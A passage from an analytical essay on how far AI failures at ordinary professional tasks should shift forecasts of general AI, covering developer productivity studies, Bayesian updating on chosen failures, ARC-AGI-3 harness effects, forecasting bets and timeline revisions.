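where $h$ is the usual horizon. With $h$ at 60 minutes, a success rate of 99% is possible only on tasks shorter than about 36 seconds. Epoch AI warned that such extrapolations are unreliable, but the point survives a large error.

This answer has weakened over time. Lee reports that by February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. The same formula gives 99% reliability on tasks of about seven minutes, which is long enough for many emails. METR's range for that model was 5 to 66 hours, so the seven-minute figure could be as low as 3 minutes or as high as 40. It also applies only to software tasks.

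The third answer holds up better. The article's author went through real emails from the past year and noted what had stopped an AI from replying:

| Email received | What the AI lacked |
|---|---|
| An offer to talk about a possible job | Whether the author was interested, and when he was free |
| A follow-up to a conversation about a project | What they had said in the conversation |
| A request for comments on someone's work | Expertise in the specific topic |
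| A request for advice about working in Epoch AI's field | A sense of what the work is like and how Epoch AI operates |

Only the third row is clearly about ability, and later models may well have the expertise. In the other three, the model could write the email if it knew what to say. The author could have fixed part of the first row in minutes by sharing a calendar. To fix the second, the people involved would have to record their conversations, which raises privacy and security problems. The fourth involves knowledge the author gained by working there.

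So the example doesn't fit neatly under inability or non-use. A new human assistant would also fail on the first morning, but within a few months would learn which jobs interest the author and how Epoch AI works, mostly without deliberate teaching. A model that can't do the same with equal access lacks an ability, but if nobody has given it that access, its failure shows little about what it could do.

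### What happened when programmers used AI

Programming is the best place to study AI adoption, because the tools are good, many people use them and the software records what they do. Two large studies from 2026 found big increases in activity, but much smaller or less certain gains in the results it was meant to produce.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. It did not limit spending on AI tools.

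Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers found no sign that developers had split their work to game the target, since the typical pull request got larger. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed about the same.

AI may not have caused all of the doubling. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after taking up AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months, and found an increase of about 1.5 times. The rest of the rise occurred among all developers at once, and could have come from better models or something unrelated to AI.

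More of the work shifted to the people who review code. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by automated tools rose from 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The rate of reverted changes held steady, which is some reassurance about quality, but that rate wouldn't reflect code that works today and is hard to maintain later.

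Demirer and colleagues looked further along the process, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones from a year earlier. The figures below are for developers who used all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone:

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
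| Saved sets of code changes ("commits") | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Software releases | 30% |

They explain the decline with a *weak-link* model, in which each stage needs both the output of the previous stage and human effort. How much extra code helps depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output is

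$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $X$ is the amount of code, $H$ is human effort on reviewing and releasing it, and the exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If both start at 1 and AI raises $X$ to 2.8, output rises by 24%. If AI produced unlimited code, output would rise by only 26%. The equal weights are invented, but the lesson is general. Once people are the bottleneck, further improvement in the first task hardly matters.

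The study also covered four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose, especially on Apple's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The data don't show whether many of the extra apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet. The study also leaves out enterprise software, which is made for businesses and other organisations. The company that He and colleagues studied sells such software.

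A third study, Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), supports the idea of a bottleneck in review. Across 718 firms, it found that coding agents led to longer reviews, more comments and a larger share of changes needing revision. He et al. also found longer reviews, but no increase in rounds of revision. Extra revisions would mean that the AI's code was worse or harder to judge, not just that there was more of it.

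These results show that economic effects can be weak even when models are capable. Models could clearly write code, yet releases rose by only 30%. The bottleneck depends on models' reliability as well as on adoption. People review AI's code partly because they can't yet trust it, so a model that made fewer mistakes, or could catch them reliably, would ease the bottleneck even if firms adopted it no faster.

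### Slow adoption or missing ability?

Patel calls talk of slow adoption "cope for missing capabilities". He borrows an argument from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants join a new economy immediately, without any special preparation on its part. An AI with the same abilities should join even more easily. It could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and a manager could copy one that had already proved itself instead of risking a new hire. Patel reasons that since firms hire people all the time, they would hire such an AI too.

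The comparison is useful but favours his side. Immigrant doctors often need a new licence before they can practise, and the law has protected radiologists from software in a similar way. A firm that hires an engineer also knows who is responsible for mistakes and has long experience of supervising people. According to research that He and colleagues cite, heavy investment in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s produced gains only after firms reorganised their work and staff learned new skills.

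Patel's own experience shows how hard it is to infer a model's usefulness from its abilities. He writes that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. He takes its failure to do so as a sign that jobs require more than he had realised. Someone who thinks adoption is slow could instead conclude that firms need more time.

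Slow adoption can't explain why models fail tests, because a model can take a test without any firm adopting it. When Fable 5.2 failed 141 freelance projects, managers' habits and licensing laws played no part. Slow adoption may help explain why firms use models for less than the models can do in tests. Sceptics who cite AI's small effect on employment as evidence of inability confuse these two problems, as do enthusiasts who blame slow adoption for benchmark failures.

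For the gap between tests and use, several kinds of data would help to tell the explanations apart:

| What to measure | If slow adoption is the obstacle | If missing ability is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Output of people who keep using the same model | Rises for a long time as they reorganise their work | Levels off early |
| Use of AI after a better model appears | Changes slowly | Jumps within weeks |
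| New firms with no old systems or habits | Hand over much more work than established firms | Hand over only a little more |
| Reasons for rejecting AI's work | Rules, habits or lack of access to files | Errors made with full information |

The company that set out to double its output offers partial evidence on the first three. On average, developers gained about as much from AI six months after starting as they had after three, so the gain seems to have levelled off. But the heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, which suggests untapped potential, unless productive people use the tools more. AI users didn't clearly pull ahead of non-users after new models came out, but few non-users remained by then, and the company had no record of who used which model.

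Developers gained 44% in codebases started since 2022 and a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. The difference could support either side, because teams working on older code may have slower habits and procedures, or the code may depend on decisions that nobody wrote down and that a model can't work out.

There is less good data on why people reject AI's work. In a 2025 survey that Epoch AI cites, 27% of respondents said they never deliberately used AI at work. Of these, 58% said the tools were not helpful, required or used for their work, 14% didn't understand how to use them, and 12% didn't trust them. Not knowing how to use the tools is therefore not the main reason people give, but the most common answer combines "not helpful", which is about the tools' ability, with "not required", which is about the employer.

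A firm could get a clearer answer by giving an agent and a newly hired assistant the same job for three months, with the same files, colleagues to question and corrections. If both did well, the earlier obstacle was the agent's lack of access to these things. If the agent made as few mistakes as the assistant in the first week but many more in the twelfth, Patel would be right about learning on the job.

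## How much should one failed task change a forecast?

An AI failure on one ordinary professional task should usually change a forecast only a little, because such failures are likely whether or not general AI is close. An unexpected success should change it more. Either result is much weaker evidence if someone searched for it, and a failure may also reflect the test more than the model. In 2026 the best score on one set of puzzle games rose from under 1% to almost 100% in just over five months, partly because developers changed how the models kept track of their own reasoning.

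### Bayes' rule and a failed circuit board

*Bayes' rule* gives the new odds on a hypothesis $H$ after an observation $E$:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose the hypothesis is that AI will do most remote professional work within two years, and a forecaster gives it a 40% chance. A general-purpose model then tries to route a circuit board. The forecaster thinks it would fail with probability 0.6 if the hypothesis is true and 0.9 if it is false. If the model fails:

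1. The old odds are 0.4/0.6, or 2/3.
2. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.9, which is also 2/3.
3. The new odds are 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

If the model succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.1, or 4. The new odds are 8/3 and the forecast rises to about 73%.

So a failure lowers the forecast by 9 percentage points, while a success raises it by 33. The failure changes the forecast less because the forecaster already thought it 78% likely (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9). The average of the two possible new forecasts, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal the original 40% (0.78 × 31% + 0.22 × 73%). Someone who would lower the forecast after a failure must therefore be willing to raise it after a success. Sceptics who count only failures as evidence break this rule, as do enthusiasts who count only successes.

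The inputs to this calculation are judgements, because there is no data on how often models can route a board when AI is two years from doing most remote work. The table keeps the 40% starting point and the 0.9 chance of failure if the hypothesis is false, and changes only the chance of failure if it is true.

| Chance of failure if AI will do most remote work within two years | Forecast after a failure | Forecast after a success |
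|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 39% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 31% | 73% |
| 0.3 | 18% | 82% |

Someone who expects routing to be among the last tasks AI learns would choose the first row. The last row suits someone who thinks an AI close to doing most office work would surely have mastered a puzzle with exact rules. The two can agree on what happened in the test and still disagree about what it means.

Past results can narrow the choice a little. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 99 Remote Labor Index projects in November 2026. Thirteen months earlier, Manus had passed only six projects in total, so it must have failed at least 93 of those 99. For this kind of work, an agent was almost certain to fail a job that a successor could do about a year later. That favours the higher numbers in the first column, though the evaluators had also given later agents more time and better software.

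The date of the failure also matters, because a model that fails two years before the deadline has time to improve. If the model still can't route a board one month before the deadline, the forecaster might give that failure only a 0.1 chance of happening under the hypothesis. The same 40% would then fall to about 7%.

The forecaster can keep updating as results come in. In November 2026 an agent routed all ten medium-sized boards, but it used a harness people had built for routing, so the success was less surprising than it would have been from a model working alone. If the success had a probability of 0.7 under the hypothesis and 0.4 otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 1.75 and the forecast rises from 31% to 44%, slightly above its starting value.

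### Failures and successes that people chose

The calculation assumed the forecaster picked the task before knowing the result, but critics often look through many tasks for one that AI does badly.

Suppose there are 50 ordinary professional tasks, and that a general-purpose model fails each one independently, either with probability 0.2 (the model is good) or with probability 0.6 (it is mediocre). The chance that a critic who checks all 50 finds at least one failure is

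$$1 - 0.8^{50} = 0.99999 \quad\text{or}\quad 1 - 0.4^{50} \approx 1$$

The likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1 because the critic would find a failure with either model, so hearing about one should not change anybody's view of which model this is. A longer list of failures doesn't help much if we don't know how many tasks the critic tried. The good model would fail at least six of the 50 tasks about 95% of the time, so even six real failures would barely help distinguish the two models.

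Now suppose a researcher draws ten tasks at random and the model fails six. The likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{0.6^6 \times 0.4^4}{0.2^6 \times 0.8^4} = \frac{3^6}{2^4} \approx 46$$

The evidence favours the mediocre model by 46 to 1, so someone who started at even odds should now be about 98% sure the model is mediocre. The critic and the researcher could be reporting the same six failures, but the researcher also says how many tasks were tried and promises not to choose them by their results.

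In the same way, companies choose which successes to publicize. A model that succeeds at each task only 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at at least one of 50, which its maker can then show in a demo. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with a score of 99.9% on the puzzle games and 98% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%...* (2026) pointed out that the puzzle score had been much lower in another setup, and that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work. The GDPval score may have been disappointing, or nobody may have paid experts to grade the work yet. OpenAI did publish Astra's 41.4% on routine office processes, so it didn't withhold every low score.

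Chosen examples can show that something is possible or that a universal claim is false, but they are nearly useless for estimating how often AI succeeds. If a system had one chance in a million of proving a famous theorem by luck, trying 50 theorems would give it one chance in 20,000 of proving any of them, so a single correct proof would still be excellent evidence that it can do hard mathematics. One chosen failure is also enough to refute the claim that AI can do every task, which is the strictest of the three meanings of generality.

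### Failures with a common cause

The ratio of 46 to 1 also depends on the ten results being independent. If the model can't read a screen, it will fail at booking a flight, filling in a tax form and editing a film. These failures all come from the same weakness, though a critic could present them as separate failures in travel, accounting and cinema.

Statisticians have a rough correction for this. If the results of $n$ tasks have an average correlation $\rho$ with each other, they carry about as much information as

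$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten tasks with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8. Scaling down the evidence in proportion turns 46 to 1 into roughly 2 to 1. Since AI abilities partly rise together, and many tasks need the same tools, few collections of failures deserve to count in full.

Similar successes should be discounted in the same way. A model that proves ten theorems using the same proof checker has shown less breadth than one that proves a theorem, closes a company's accounts and writes a workable roster.

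Repeated failures can also share a cause in the test itself, so retesting a model in a different setup is more informative than repeating the same test. Suppose a forecaster gives a model a 50% chance of being able to do a certain job, and the test setup makes capable models fail half the time, while incapable ones always fail. One failure lowers the forecast to 33%. If the setup either always or never makes a given capable model fail, a second failure in the same setup adds no information. A second failure in a different setup with the same 50% flaw rate would lower the forecast to 20%.

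### Performance and competence

Linguists and psychologists distinguish what someone can do, their *competence*, from what they do on a given occasion, their *performance*. An exhausted speaker makes grammatical mistakes without having forgotten the grammar. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to machines in 2020, arguing that a fair comparison has to put people and machines under similar constraints. Image-recognition programs, for example, change their answers when somebody alters a picture too faintly for people to notice. Part of people's advantage here is that their eyes can't register the change, so the result isn't enough to show that they understand the picture better.

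The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf have made a similar case about language models. One mistake they describe is overlooking conditions, such as an unclear instruction or too little room to work, that stop a competent model from performing well. The other is denying that a model is competent just because it reaches the answer in a way people don't.

The puzzle games are called ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation released them in March 2026 as part of a series that Chollet began in 2019. Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and offers a few actions, but doesn't state the rules or the goal. The player has to experiment to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time, and 100% means matching or beating the human baseline on every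 level.

People could solve every game in ARC-AGI-3. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models at launch scored 0.51%. The ARC Prize Foundation then studied 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both stayed below 1%, and concluded that the models kept making the same few reasoning errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

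In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called this score "scandalous" for a model that was otherwise so able. OpenAI's researchers were also puzzled, since the model had just proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. They found that the harness was part of the problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two changes. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move. The other, compaction, shortens a long record so that the model can keep using it. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

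The foundation decided to publish scores from two setups. Its standard harness works the same way for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other setup, the "provider adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | not reported |
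| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The effort setting also made a large difference within the standard harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists scores for Astra from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, Astra never scored below 96.7%, even with the reasoning setting at "none". The best run cost about $19,000 with the adapter, compared with $26,000 in the standard harness.

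To reach the top score, Astra needed both to be a better model and to keep its reasoning. The two columns of the table therefore don't support crediting the harness alone, as *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) does. Under the standard harness, which gave every model the same help, the best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, and most of that gain has to come from the model. The two settings alone were not enough for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its best official score was 13.33%, on the public games, and three times that is only 40%.

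The adapter stopped the system from discarding the model's thoughts after every move. It also gave Astra no information about the games. The people in the comparison group had no notepad, but they could remember their earlier turns. By Firestone's standard, the adapter probably gives the fairer comparison with people, and the standard harness the fairer comparison between models. ARC Prize instead defends the standard harness on the ground that a truly general system should manage with only its own notes. By that test, Astra's successor is still almost 30 points short.

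More elaborate harnesses are harder to interpret. Zeng and colleagues built Schema, a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 99% on the public games with Schema, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95%, with no change to the models themselves. But the researchers had told the models how to approach the games, and working that out is part of what ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to test. They also reran every game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or a higher effort setting and kept the better result. Still, a model that scored 13% in July could evidently write a correct program for almost every game once it was told to.

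For a company that wants to use a model tomorrow, performance matters most, and 7.8% would have been a good reason not to buy. A forecaster cares more about competence, because engineers can repair a bad setup in weeks, while a missing ability may take years to develop. The likelihoods in the Bayesian calculation should include the chance that the setup caused the failure. That chance is higher for a new test, because few people have had time to find its faults.

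### How long claims of inability have lasted

In April 2025, one sceptic cited ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, as evidence that AI was not close to general intelligence. The sceptic wrote, correctly, that a chart of the GPT models' scores would mostly be a flat line at zero. Someone replied that scores on such puzzles might jump within one or two generations of models, as they had on other tests. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 for GPT-6.2.

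The sceptic had said that even a perfect score would not show that a system was AGI, and that the test's designers intended the test to be beaten within a few years. So the success doesn't refute the sceptic's larger view, but the flat line was still a poor guide to the next twenty months.

Here are four claims that AI could not do something, and how long each one lasted. For the ARC tests, the claim is that no AI can score 85%.

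| AI cannot yet... | Claim was true in | Claim was false by | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the chess master David Levy in a match | 1968 | 1989 | 21 years |
| Score 85% on ARC-AGI | November 2019 | December 2024 | 5 years |
| Score 85% on ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | October 2026 at the latest | under 19 months |
| Score 85% on ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | September 2026 | 5 months |

The times get shorter down the table, but the table includes only claims that have already turned out false, so the pattern may not hold for the next task a sceptic names. It leaves out claims that still hold, because nobody knows yet how long they will last. "AI cannot replace radiologists" has held since Hinton's forecast in 2016, and "machines cannot do all the work a man can do" still holds more than forty years after Simon's deadline.

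Leaving out the claims that are still true can badly distort an estimate of how long claims last. Suppose sceptics made ten claims two years ago. Four turned out false after six months each, and six are still true. The false claims lasted six months on average. All ten together have stood for 4 × 0.5 + 6 × 2 = 14 years, with four failures. If claims fail at a constant rate, their expected lifetime is 14 ÷ 4 = 3.5 years, seven times the average for the false claims alone.

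How long a failure lasted also depends on when you start counting. General-purpose models stopped failing on medium-sized circuit boards about four months after the first careful test, but engineers had been complaining about automatic routing for decades before that.

How long a claim stays true also depends on its wording. The claim that no AI can do well on ARC-AGI-3 was false by September, but the claim that most AI models can't was still true in November, when several new models from smaller companies and a cheaper one from Anthropic scored under 6%. One of them, Inkling 2 Small, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Cheap systems do catch up, though. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best ARC-AGI-2 score in the foundation's 2025 contest, where teams have to work with very little computing, was 24%, at a cost of $0.20 per task. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize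 2026* that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%.

Test designers have also misjudged what AI would find hard. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation observed that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

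All three ARC tests have exact scores, and developers could measure their progress on them every week. Claims about a whole job can rarely be tested that precisely or that often. The short lifetimes in the table are therefore a reasonable guide to how long a failure on a well-known benchmark will last, but a doubtful guide to how long AI will keep failing to run a hospital's roster.

### Bets that each side has lost

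Both sides of a bet must fix the claim and the date in advance, so neither can choose the example afterwards. In 1968, David Levy bet several AI researchers, including John McCarthy, that no computer would beat him at chess within ten years. McCarthy's side expected rapid progress and lost in 1978. Levy kept challenging computers and lost to Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue, in 1989.

People who bet against AI have done worse recently. One former contestant in the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, bet that AI would not win a gold medal there before 2027. By the spring of 2025, the former contestant considered the bet lost and said they had lost several similar ones.

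In 2022 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI on human feedback, recorded a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky gave AI more than a 16% chance of reaching a gold-medal score by 2025, and Christiano gave it less than 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that score in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of about 2, which is modest evidence, since both men had thought it unlikely. It also doesn't fit a contest between forecasting from failures and forecasting from trends, because it was Christiano who expected AI to follow smooth trends, and the trends he had in mind were too slow.

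People who relied on trends have been most clearly wrong about practical work, as Musk was about self-driving cars, but they have also overestimated general progress. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and soon surpasses people at everything. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's numerical predictions after a year and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, with more data, they thought 75% was closer.

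Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, another forecast that can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to define the prediction precisely enough to score it, and gave it around a 6% chance of coming true. Redwood is an AI safety group whose staff take the possibility of general AI very seriously, so both sides of this disagreement follow the trends in AI.

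Sceptics make a good objection that a trend continues only while its causes do, and a chart doesn't show those causes. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew 300-fold in three years, from $100 million to $30 billion. One sceptic calculated that another six years at that rate would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion, more than 24 times the world economy's output. The sceptic offered to bet that revenue would be below $200 billion on 1 June 2027, roughly the level that one more year of the trend would produce.

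The objection that a trend needs an explanation applies to failures too. "AI has always failed at this" describes a flat trend, and we need to explain why it stays flat. On ARC-AGI-3, two settings were part of the explanation.

These few bets can't show which method is better. People bet on contests and benchmarks because the results are clear, and few have found a way to bet on whether AI can do a ward manager's job. Contests and benchmarks are also where developers find it easiest to make progress.

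### The AI Futures Project's revision

The AI Futures Project updates its forecasts every few months, so readers can see what evidence changed them. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his middle estimate for AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported hardly any change. The three forecasters had become less happy with METR's time horizons as a basis for forecasting, because nobody knows how long the horizon must be before AI could replace programmers. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI was speeding up programmers at AI companies.

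A much larger change came less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest of the group, had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028. In January, Lifland's middle estimate for that had been around 2035.

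Their main evidence was a METR study of Anthropic. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. On an index that combines many tests into one score, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved by about 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with about 15 before. That is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Multiplying the extra 0.9 by 0.8 gives 0.72, so AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it would have without that help.

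This surprised the forecasters. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. The speed-up also put AI's contribution about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which had looked too fast in February.

By Bayes' rule, an observation with a 4% chance under the old model and, say, a 50% chance under a faster one favours the faster one by more than 12 to 1. But the forecasters observed only METR's estimate of the speed-up. That estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on assumptions about how hard the test questions are. The 80% was openly a guess, and the public version of the report leaves out the evidence for ruling out faster growth in computing as the cause. Suppose METR's method would report such a speed-up one time in five when it hadn't happened. The estimate then has a 23% chance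 under the old model and a 60% chance under the faster one, so the ratio drops to 2.6 to 1. These numbers are invented, but they show how much of the revision depends on trusting one study.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods. Extending the recent pace of progress gives a date in the second half of 2027. Extending developers' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI performs gives late 2027. When they kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate, the middle date was February 2027, or somewhat later if the runs also had to match a smaller speed-up in May. The dates agree fairly well, but this is less impressive than agreement among independent sources would be, because several of the methods start from the same METR estimate and another starts from a graph by the company METR studied. The forecasters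 wrote the post quickly and said it might contain modelling errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

None of this evidence comes from ordinary professional tasks. Most of the tests in METR's index have clear goals and checkable results, and Marcus also expects AI to do best on tasks of that kind. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the ARC result impressive, denied that it was proof of AGI and predicted "loads of problems" with open-ended work in the real world. Epoch AI's trials on its own work a month later supported his prediction, since none of the models met its standard for staff.

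The AI Futures Project can accept all of that. In its account, AI first becomes good at programming and AI research, then helps build successors that learn everything else. Models could therefore keep failing at rosters and large circuit boards until shortly before they can do nearly any job, so such a failure is almost equally likely whether general AI is near or far. This is the first row of the earlier table, where a failure moves the forecast from 40% to 39%. A sceptic who thinks AI must master jobs one at a time would choose a row further down.

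If a theory predicts that AI will fail at routine work until nearly the end of its development, such failures are hard to use as a test of it. Its supporters therefore have to accept tests elsewhere, most naturally in AI research. In Epoch AI's trials of such research, GPT-6 Astra mistook the results of its own botched experiment for a discovery. Anyone who expects AI to automate its own development first should give that mistake more weight than a failure to finish a circuit board.

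## Which tasks are better signals of general ability?

The best signals are complete jobs that developers haven't trained models to do and that some current systems pass and others fail. The jobs should be chosen from a long list by a fixed rule. The system should get no more detailed instructions than an employee would, and someone who needs the result should judge it. None of the well-known tests of general AI meets all these conditions. Among the tasks people usually argue about, sampled freelance projects come closest.

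### What makes a task informative

Forecasters need a rule that picks tasks before anyone knows the results, because critics can find failures and companies can find successes at almost any level of AI ability. They can draw the tasks from official lists of occupations. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) derived more than 3,000 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and collected over 17,000 evaluations from workers in those jobs. AI did well across a wide range of tasks and was improving quickly. Its gains were mostly broad and gradual, with little sign of sudden jumps on small groups of tasks. The researchers included only tasks that consist of text, a stated rule that can still bias the results but lets readers see that work such as film editing and work on circuit boards was left out.

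Training is a harder problem. When developers have drilled a model on a task, its success there is weak evidence of ability on other tasks. Test designers can respond by using obscure or secret tasks. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes puzzles from a game that Epoch AI has not named. Models have improved at these puzzles, although developers are unlikely to have trained them on the game. This is mild evidence that benchmark scores rise together partly because of a shared ability, and not only because developers train models on each task separately. Epoch AI adds that it is less clear how far skills carry over to tasks that are hard to check.

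A good test should also leave some facts out of the brief, because finding them is part of most jobs. The agent then needs somebody to ask, or the test will reward lucky guesses. Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates, leaves the most for the agent to find out. But it is a single case, and nobody can rerun it with another model under the same conditions.

Someone who would have to use the work should judge it. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), agents attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. They often wrote working code that automatic scoring would have overrated, because poor formatting, too few tests or low general quality made it hard to use as written.

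Judges also need time to find flaws in AI work. A researcher at METR (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write text versions of two card games, scored them in March and examined one again in July. The second time, the researcher found moderate problems that only close study or an experienced player would be likely to catch. The researcher had the impression that AI work often looks worse the longer one examines it, while first impressions of human work are more reliable.

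Good judges are expensive, but some institutions already employ them. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students'. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests evaluating AI work the same way through conference prizes, law reviews and short-story contests.

### How much one result can reveal

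A task also has to be at a difficulty where systems differ, and statistics gives an exact measure of this. Take a model whose chance $P$ of passing a task follows the S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with slope $\alpha$. If the model's capability rises slightly, $P$ rises at the rate $\alpha P(1-P)$. A single pass or fail also varies by luck, with variance $P(1-P)$. The *information* in the result is the square of the rate divided by the variance:

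$$I = \frac{\left[\alpha P(1-P)\right]^2}{P(1-P)} = \alpha^2 P(1-P)$$

The total information from independent tasks is the sum of the information from each, and the standard error of the capability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of that total. The table shows how many tasks it takes to reduce the standard error to half a point on the capability scale, assuming a slope of 1.

| Chance of passing | Information per task | Tasks needed |
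|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 25 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 45 |
| 1% | about 0.01 | about 400 |

One task that a model passes half the time therefore gives about as much information about its ability as 25 tasks that it passes 1% or 99% of the time, because the results of those tasks are nearly certain in advance. If all the projects in the Remote Labor Index were equally hard, the information from each would have been about 0.024 for the best agent in October 2025 and 0.24 for the best agent in November 2026.

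The slope measures how strongly success on a task depends on the ability being measured. Halving the slope cuts the information the task gives about that ability by three-quarters. When a model fails because its harness gives it a garbled picture of the circuit board, a more capable model would fail too, so the slope is close to zero.

Because the formula averages over success and failure, it gives a low value to a task with a 1% chance of success, even though a success would be very informative. The value also changes with capability. With a slope of 1, a task three points too hard for today's models provides about 0.045 units of information, but it will provide the maximum of 0.25 once capability has risen by three points. Forecasters should therefore include some tasks that every current model fails, and expect to learn little from them at first.

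Researchers can still easily find tasks that are the right difficulty to be informative. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models to find the step in the manual where each part first appears. The best models got about 40%, which is close to the most informative level, and people can probably do the task in well under half an hour. However, it tests one skill rather than a whole job.

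### Jobs and checklists

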